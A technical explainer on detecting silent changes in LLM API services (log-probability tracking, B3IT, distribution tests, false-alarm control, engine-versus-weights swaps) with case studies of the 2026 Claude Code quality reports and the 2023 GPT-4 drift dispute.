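Repeating a full test frequently is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's method instead sends the letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Numerical noise makes these values fluctuate, so the method averages them over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. If one token's average moves from −0.70 to −0.75 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, the mean absolute difference is 0.075. Shuffling the requests between the periods then gives a p-value, as in Model Equality Testing.

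Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915 in detecting 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. Asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878 and would cost $332 a year if repeated hourly, compared with $0.14 for log-probability tracking. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of further training. Its main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

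They also monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No one has independently confirmed any of them. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that detects changes in a model from its text output alone. It uses prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of 1, raising one of two tied logits by 0.01 raises that token's probability from 50% to only 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, the same change raises it to more than 99.99%. A tiny change in the arithmetic can therefore make a prompt that used to produce two common answers produce only one.

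To find prompts for which the top tokens are nearly tied, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get different answers. The answers differ because numerical noise can change which token the engine picks. An engine with batch-invariant kernels should always give the same answer to the same prompt, so B3IT would find no ties there. A tester could instead check whether the answers had changed over time.

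B3IT records 50 answers to each of five prompts, then compares them with three new answers per prompt at each check. On altered versions of nine models it had an AUC of 0.90, while the best competing text-only test scored 0.61 at the same price. The researchers found usable prompts on 73 to 78% of 131 endpoints. They then monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier group for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes: on 29 January, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

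Single-token checks miss several kinds of fault. Prefill produces the first token, so the check never runs the decode kernels. A one-token prompt also can't expose a fault that affects only long texts, like the one in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's indexer. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would hit an hourly check about once every five days, too rarely to change the average.

These monitors also compare a service only with its own past, so any fault present when monitoring began becomes part of the baseline.

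Some related tests have different purposes. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by their one-token answers, using data from 165 models that cost less than $35 to collect. With about 120 requests, the false-alarm and miss rates were both 10.6%, and with the full set of prompts both fell to 7.3%. At those error rates, the test may be useful for detecting a substituted model, but not for an hourly alarm. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a service chooses each available tool. Tests of ordinary text don't measure this, and neither do the scores in Kimi's tool-call test.

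### Access, cost and false alarms

| Test | What the tester needs | Requests to the service per test | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text from the service and a reference | 200 to 250 | Under $1 per prompt set in the 2024 audit | Target of 5% in simulations, 1% in the audit |
| Rank test | Text from the service, plus the weights | 100 | 100 short replies, plus 10,000 generated locally | Target of 5% |
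| Ventor-QTest, digit choices | Text from the service and probabilities from a reference | 600 | About $0.003 | Target of 5% across all services together |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities from the service | 10 in the benchmark | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Unknown on live services |
| B3IT | Text at temperature zero | 15 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Unknown on live services |

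The yearly costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices. On the cheaper endpoints that B3IT monitored, hourly checks would cost $0.52 a year on average. The second part of *Ventor-QTest* is much more demanding because it needs 10,000 requests to the reference for each service.

These tests can raise false alarms more often than their target rate. When Zhu and colleagues compared copies of the same model on two types of GPU, false alarms occurred in 6 to 9% of trials with the rank test and 8 to 14% with Model Equality Testing, although both tests had a target of 5%. The targets assume that a correct service has exactly the same output distribution as the reference, but numerical noise makes the two differ. Larger samples make false alarms more likely because they can make a harmless difference statistically significant. Accepting several setups as correct, as Gao and colleagues did, reduces these false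 alarms.

Where a provider accepts a seed, the seed-based check that Karvonen and colleagues designed is stricter than comparing distributions.

### Repeated testing

A false-alarm rate of 5% may be acceptable for one test, but 8,760 hourly tests in a year would produce about 438 false alarms, and daily tests would produce about 18. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of hourly tests at 5%, each test would need a p-value below about 0.0000057. A shuffling test would need at least 175,000 shuffles to measure a p-value that small. The stricter threshold would also make the test miss more real faults.

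Gao and colleagues applied this correction across their three sets of prompts. They also repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint only if at least half the tests showed a difference. If the ten tests were independent and each had a 1% false-alarm rate, five or more would give false alarms about once in 40 million attempts.

*Ventor-QTest* uses Holm's method, which applies the strictest limit to the smallest p-value and relaxes it gradually for the larger ones. All six third-party services had a corrected p-value of 0.00035, which is about the lowest that 20,000 simulated samples can give for a group of seven tests.

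For log-probability tracking, the researchers used a practical rule instead. They compared each 24-hour period with the one before and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. This avoids reporting ordinary fluctuations, but a fault that spreads slowly from server to server may never cause a large enough difference between consecutive periods.

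B3IT shows how easily a very small sample can mislead. If two tokens are equally likely, three new answers will all be the same 25% of the time, even when nothing has changed. A rule that treated a missing token as proof of a change would raise false alarms at that rate when checking a single prompt. With ten answers, the rate would fall to 0.2%. For live services, B3IT averaged over the available prompts and counted only differences that lasted at least four days, which also excludes faults fixed within hours.

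An operator can run a lightweight monitor and use a stricter second test to confirm its alarms. An hourly monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year. If the second test had a rate of 0.1%, it would confirm only about one of those false alarms every 11 years. The second test has to use new replies, because the ones that triggered the alarm may be unusual by chance.

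### A difference without a cause

When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's inference service, Model Equality Testing reported a difference in every trial. The service had left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. Because the test compares characters position by position, few characters matched even when the words were the same. After the researchers put the space back, the test reported a difference in 21% of trials. With the space still missing, the rank test had reported a difference in only 19% of trials, because it scores how likely the tokens are instead of comparing characters.

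The first result was correct, because the service's text did differ from the reference's. But damaged weights, a new system prompt or another model could have produced the same p-value. A p-value measures how surprising the difference would be if the two services were identical, and does not identify its cause. Log-probability tracking has the same limit. On one Chutes endpoint, the decoded tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attributed to a superficial change in the tokenizer.

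A difference can also be harmless to the user. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of a discrepancy and the difference in programming scores (R² = 0.39). In *Ventor-QTest*, the seven services scored between 69.7% and 74.7% on GPQA-Diamond, with no clear relation to either measure of deviation. Aliyun had by far the highest digit-choice score, but it passed 50.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line, compared with 53.9% for DeepSeek's own service.

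DigitalOcean passed only 37.1% of the tasks, and its pass rate fell from 83% on the shortest quarter to 14% on the longest. It also had the largest deviations in long texts, so Wu and colleagues suggest that occasional severe deviations may do more harm in long tasks. But 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, which a slow but correct service could also cause. The researchers also measured the deviations and ran the tasks at different times.

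## Separating an engine fault from a change in the model

When a service's replies differ from last month's, the cause could be the application, the prompt, the engine, the hardware or the weights. An operator can find it by changing one of these at a time and checking whether the difference disappears. It makes sense to start with quick checks of the model's input, because comparing two engines is pointless if they receive different prompts.

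If complaints began an hour after a new engine version went live, the operator should reverse that change before trying anything else. Whenever a step makes the problem disappear, the operator should also undo the step and see whether the problem returns, because some faults come and go by themselves, as Claude's token selector bug did in 2025.

### What the model receives

The first step is to save a failing request exactly as the application sent it, then repeat it with the system prompt, tools and sampling settings from before the complaints. Settings alone can change the results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a test of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, in which only the maximum reply length changed. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, which cut off every reply, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The scoring program has to stay the same too.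 In another test, three rules for finding the final answer in the same saved replies gave scores between 54.59% and 90.37%.

The next step is to compare the token IDs that reach the model with those from a reference implementation. This check comes early because it needs only one request and the IDs must match exactly.

If the token IDs differ, or the engine doesn't expose them, the operator can build the prompt outside the engine and send it to a lower-level endpoint. In vLLM, `/v1/chat/completions` applies the chat template and parses tool calls, while `/v1/completions` accepts a finished prompt and returns the model's raw text. If the problem disappears, the fault is probably in the template handling or the parser. The engineer in vLLM's account of Kimi K2 found the template fault this way, and also found the irregular call IDs in the raw text. A lower-level endpoint can still alter the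 prompt, as Ollama's raw mode does, so the operator should check the token IDs again.

### Inside the engine

If the model receives the right tokens but still replies badly, the operator should run the request alone and then in a batch with other traffic. If the fault appears only in the batch, it is probably in the scheduler, the attention mask, shared cache memory or a kernel for larger batches. A fault that appears when the request runs alone is much easier to study, because the operator can ignore other traffic. Small differences in wording between the two runs aren't evidence of a fault, since batches of four slightly shifted the results of vLLM and SGLang in tests by Pape and colleagues.

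The operator can then turn off caching, speculative decoding and quantization one at a time to see whether one of them is causing the problem. Caching and strict speculative decoding should not change the quality of the replies, so a clear improvement without one of them suggests a bug. Some loss of quality is normal with quantization, so if the replies improve without it, the operator should then compare the quantized model's replies with those from the expanded weights to check for a bug.

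If turning off an engine feature improves a model's score, the improvement has to be larger than ordinary noise to count as evidence of a fault. When Pape and colleagues turned off prefix caching, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B gained 3.54 points on GPQA Diamond with Ollama and lost 0.51 with llama.cpp, which is seven more correct answers and one fewer on a 198-question test. They also made LMDeploy more predictable by changing it to always break ties between equal logits in the same way as PyTorch, but the model's score fell by 3.54 points. They found no numerical optimization that consistently raised or lowered scores, so a change of a few points on one small benchmark isn't enough to show that the cache is faulty.

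*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) uses strict speculative decoding as a control. A language model rates each reply from 1 to 7, and the average rating should be the same as with ordinary decoding. During development, differences between these averages exposed two defects in Kaplan's own setup. In the final test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the difference was +0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to +0.16).

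Changing the hardware comes later because it costs more and often changes the kernels too. If the fault appears on only one machine, that machine may be defective. If it appears on every chip of one type, the kernel for that type is more likely at fault. When Pape and colleagues moved their tests from an H100 to L40 GPUs, the largest gap between engines only rose from 16.6 to 17.2 points, so the hardware wasn't the main cause. Because rounding differs between chips, comparing scores is more reliable here than comparing text.

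### Swapping the weights and the engine

Suppose a benchmark score falls from 78 to 71 after an upgrade that replaced both the engine and the weights. Comparing the old service with the new one can't show which change was responsible. The operator therefore tests all four combinations, which in this invented example give:

| | Old engine | New engine | Effect of the new engine |
|---|---|---|---|
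| Old weights | 78 | 72 | −6 |
| New weights | 79 | 71 | −8 |
| Effect of the new weights | +1 | −1 | |

The new engine lowers the score by 6 to 8 points, while the new weights change it by at most 1 point in either direction, so the operator should look for the fault in the engine.

The swap works only if nothing else changes. Each engine needs the same launch options and hardware in both of its tests. The template, tokenizer and default sampling settings often come in the same download as the weights, so replacing the weights can replace these files too. The swap therefore comes last, after the operator has checked the prompt and settings.

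An interaction means that the engine's effect depends on the weights. In the example, the effect differs by only 2 points between the two sets of weights. If the four scores were instead 78, 77, 79 and 68, the new engine would lower the score by 1 point with the old weights and by 11 with the new ones. The new weights might use a component that the old ones lack and that the new engine computes wrongly, or they might produce larger numbers that overflow one of the engine's kernels. Comparing logits for the failing combination could show which.

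The table can also be misleading if both engines have the same bug, as seems to have happened with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Someone who swapped engines would then wrongly attribute the fault to the weights.

### How many runs the gaps need

Before trusting a gap between two combinations, the operator should run one of them twice. If the two runs differ by 5 points, a 6-point gap between engines means little. Repeated runs can differ even with greedy decoding. Pape and colleagues ran Qwen3 Thinking 30B on vLLM with twelve seeds, and it scored 69.28 ± 2.56 on GPQA Diamond. If the second figure is a standard deviation, two such runs would differ by 6 points or more about one time in ten.

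The operator should use the same questions for every combination. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number needed as

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the gap to detect, and ω² measures how much the true gap varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure how much repeated answers to the same question vary in each setup, and K is the number of answers per question. In one of Miller's examples, a 198-question test can reliably detect a gap of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

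That example compares two different models. The true gap should vary less between two engines running the same weights, so suppose ω² is 0.03 and each σ² is 0.08. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the operator would need roughly:

| Gap to detect | Questions, one answer each | Questions, four answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 230 | 90 |
| 6 points | 410 | 150 |
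| Interaction of 2 points | 7,400 | 2,700 |
| 1 point | 15,000 | 5,500 |

Detecting an interaction takes twice as many questions as detecting a simple gap of the same size, because an interaction is the difference between two gaps. A 500-question test could therefore be large enough to show that the new engine is worse, but not that the 2-point interaction is real. If the measured effect of the new weights were +1 point, the true effect could be anywhere from about −3 to +5 points.

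Four answers to each of 150 questions aren't 600 independent results. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that treating them as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. Repeating questions doesn't help when an engine returns the same answers every time, as several did in Pape and colleagues' greedy tests, so the operator needs more questions in that case.

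Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two setups are equally good. Kaplan decided in advance that 0.3 rating points was the smallest difference that would matter, and called two setups equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference stayed within ±0.3. His 220 prompts gave a margin of error of about ±0.11 points, and a margin of ±0.05 would have required about 1,100 prompts.

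### Claude Code in April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case in which the first step of the diagnostic order was the important one. Users had complained for weeks that Claude was getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, its programming tool, and two related products:

| Dates (2026) | Problem | Models |
|---|---|---|
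| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | Loss of earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | A prompt limiting the length of replies | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence, but users noticed, and most of them kept the new default. A daily benchmark that set the effort level explicitly would have missed this change.

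The loss of reasoning came from an attempt to make old sessions faster to resume. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude could still see its earlier actions but had less and less record of why it had taken them, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also caused cache misses, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

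The application caused these symptoms by removing reasoning from the request, which the engine then processed correctly. The symptoms could easily suggest a damaged KV cache, but comparing the saved requests from two successive turns would have shown the missing reasoning.

The new line in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added the line on the day it released Opus 4.7, so users of the new model got new weights and a new prompt together. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time, they found that this line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% on one evaluation. This comparison is a small version of the swap. The loss was the same with either set of weights, which points to the prompt.

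Anthropic reports that it could immediately confirm its API and inference layer were unaffected, but doesn't explain how. Finding the causes took much longer. The changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning also hid the deletion bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version customers get.

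### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* compares this episode with the complaints about GPT-4 in 2023. The provider had released a new version of GPT-4, and people disputed whether it was less capable or merely answered differently.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. According to the original figures, as reported by Business Insider, GPT-4 correctly identified whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of replies that ran directly and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

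Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that these results didn't show a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, both versions were equally bad at the task.

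Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. The March version scored 84.0% and the June version 51.1%, so a large gap remained. The choice of numbers may explain much of the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who excluded composites with factors below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those are divisible by 2 or 5, which the March version could recognise. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, which is close to the share divisible by 2 or 5.

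Much of the remaining gap came from GPT-4 responding differently to instructions. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but the June version answered only yes or no, so the average reply fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without the request for steps, the scores were 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a gap of about 9 points instead of 33.

The apparent collapse in programming performance was mainly due to formatting. The June version put Markdown code markers around its programs, and the test submitted the whole reply as code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code inside was correct. In the revised study, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, and the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. With only 50 problems, that difference could be due to chance.

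Chen and colleagues argued that the formatting was still a problem because the prompt had asked for code only. Software that runs a model's reply directly would have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that such changes can harm users as much as a loss of ability does. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) summarised the evidence as showing that behaviour had changed for certain prompts, and that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability.

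The study did check for random variation. Between the March and June versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed, whereas running the same version twice changed 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between versions. A change in the engine still might, because OpenAI ran both versions and the researchers had access only to the API.

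### What outsiders can settle about a closed model

Customers can check everything on their own side of the API. They can save complete requests, replay them with explicit settings, and compare the results with those from the provider's application. If a request gets good answers through the API but bad ones in the application, the application is the likely cause. With enough replies, a distribution test can also show that the service's output has changed.

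Such a test can't separate an engine fault from a change in the weights. An unchanged API name doesn't rule out new weights, because a provider can point the name at a new version without telling anyone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, which could have come from either cause.

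A test may find nothing because it is too weak. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried to detect a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model served in place of the 16-bit original. With a prompt that allowed many possible answers, the test flagged 42% of queries to the copy, but with a prompt with more predictable answers it flagged only 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%. Zhu and colleagues found that differences between 16-bit and 8-bit models can be even harder to detect.

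Some closed models are available through several cloud services, so customers can compare services as a partial substitute for swapping the engine. If Claude fails on Anthropic's API but not on Amazon Bedrock, and both run the same weights, the serving system is the likely cause. Customers have to trust the provider that the weights are the same. If Claude fails on both services, their different engines may share a bug, or the weights may have changed. Customers also can't tell from replies alone whether a change was deliberate.

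Providers could settle some of these questions by disclosing more. Pape and colleagues recommend that providers include with each reply a system fingerprint, a label that changes whenever the serving system does. If providers labelled the weights and the engine separately, customers could compare replies from two engine versions with the same weights. Providers often introduce a new version gradually, so customers could make this comparison while both versions were in service, without having planned an experiment. The labels could be arbitrary codes that reveal nothing about how the engine works.

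If providers stated the precision at which they serve a model, customers could judge whether a lower score is within the normal loss from quantization. A dated change log, with the share of requests each change affected, would let customers match the start of a problem to a deployment. The log wouldn't need to identify any change as a fault. An entry for Anthropic's load-balancing change on 29 August 2025 would have given users a place to start looking on the day their complaints rose.

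Willison (2023) remained sceptical that GPT-4 had got worse, but thought that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". Even with release notes, customers would have to rely on the provider's honesty and record-keeping. An outside auditor with access to the servers could check that the version labels were accurate and run both the old and new weights on both the old and new engines.
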